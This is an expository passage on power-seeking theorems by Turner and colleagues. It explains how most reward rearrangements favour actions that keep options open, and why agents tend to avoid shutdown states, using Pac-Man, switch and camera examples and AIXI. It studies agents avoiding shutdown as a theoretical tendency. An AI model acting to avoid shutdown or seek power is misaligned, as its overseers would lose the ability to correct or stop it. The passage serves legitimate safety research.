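The limits described so far exclude actions. Turner and colleagues instead ask which actions most goals favour. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with the player killed by a nearby ghost, alive with a cherry, or alive with an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Survival is best in four of them and death in two.

Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for finite Markov environments in which the agent sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states renamed. Under some further conditions, for any reward function over states, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. They also show that, because an agent cannot leave a shutdown state, agents that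 maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid it if they could otherwise settle in any of several other states.

This second result concerns only where agents end up. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which moving to a state with more control over the future is a detour for most reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthen the counting result. If the larger set of options contains $n$ copies of the smaller one, at least $n$ times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This holds for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, not just for maximisers. Even an agent that minimises utility avoids the ghost in four of the six cases. But the result does not apply to a learning algorithm that never finds its way out of the first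 room of a video game, because changing the rewards does not make it leave.

The strength of this tendency depends on what the utility function may take as input. Suppose an agent lives for twenty cycles. If it disconnects the switch in the first cycle, it sees dark in all twenty. If it keeps the switch connected, it sees light in the first cycle and can choose each percept after that.

- Over percept sequences, disconnecting leads to one outcome and keeping the switch leads to any of 524,288. With distinct utilities, 524,288 times as many rearrangements favour keeping it.
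- Over sequences of actions and percepts, both first actions lead to 524,288 outcomes, because pressing a disconnected switch and leaving it alone now count as different. Neither action has an advantage.
- With one reward for light and another for dark, there are only two rearrangements. The agent keeps the switch if light has the higher reward and disconnects it if dark does, so the tendency disappears again.

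When each percept has its own reward, the rewards can still tend to favour one action if it makes more kinds of percept available. For example, suppose that keeping a camera connected lets the agent look at any of 100 images forever, while disconnecting it leaves only a black screen. Then 100 times as many rearrangements of the long-run rewards favour keeping the camera connected as favour disconnecting it.

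Designers do not choose goals by rearranging utilities at random, so these ratios are not probabilities. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that does not encourage an agent to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems bear on whether AI may soon pose an existential risk.

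AIXI with a finite lifetime chooses among finitely many lotteries over finitely many percept sequences, so it fits Turner and Tadepalli's framework in principle. But a rearrangement of the outcomes must map the agent's whole set of options onto itself, and such exact symmetries are presumably rare because AIXI's mixture gives different weights to different programs. Turner and Tadepalli also do not see how to apply their theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, and AIXI's environment class includes such environments.

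A two-cycle version shows that a small asymmetry can matter. Keeping the switch lets the agent choose 11 or 10, and disconnecting it gives 00. If we assign four different utilities to the four percept sequences in all 24 ways, disconnecting is best in 8. If the agent instead believes that disconnecting has a 1% chance of giving 01 rather than 00, the theorem no longer applies, because no rearrangement turns this gamble into a certain outcome. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, disconnecting is still best in 8 of the 24 cases. Replacing the 3 with 1,000 raises this to 12, because a 1% chance of 1,000 has a higher expected utility than a certain 2. AIXI gives a positive probability to every finite percept sequence, so an improbable outcome with a very high utility can affect its choices in the same way.
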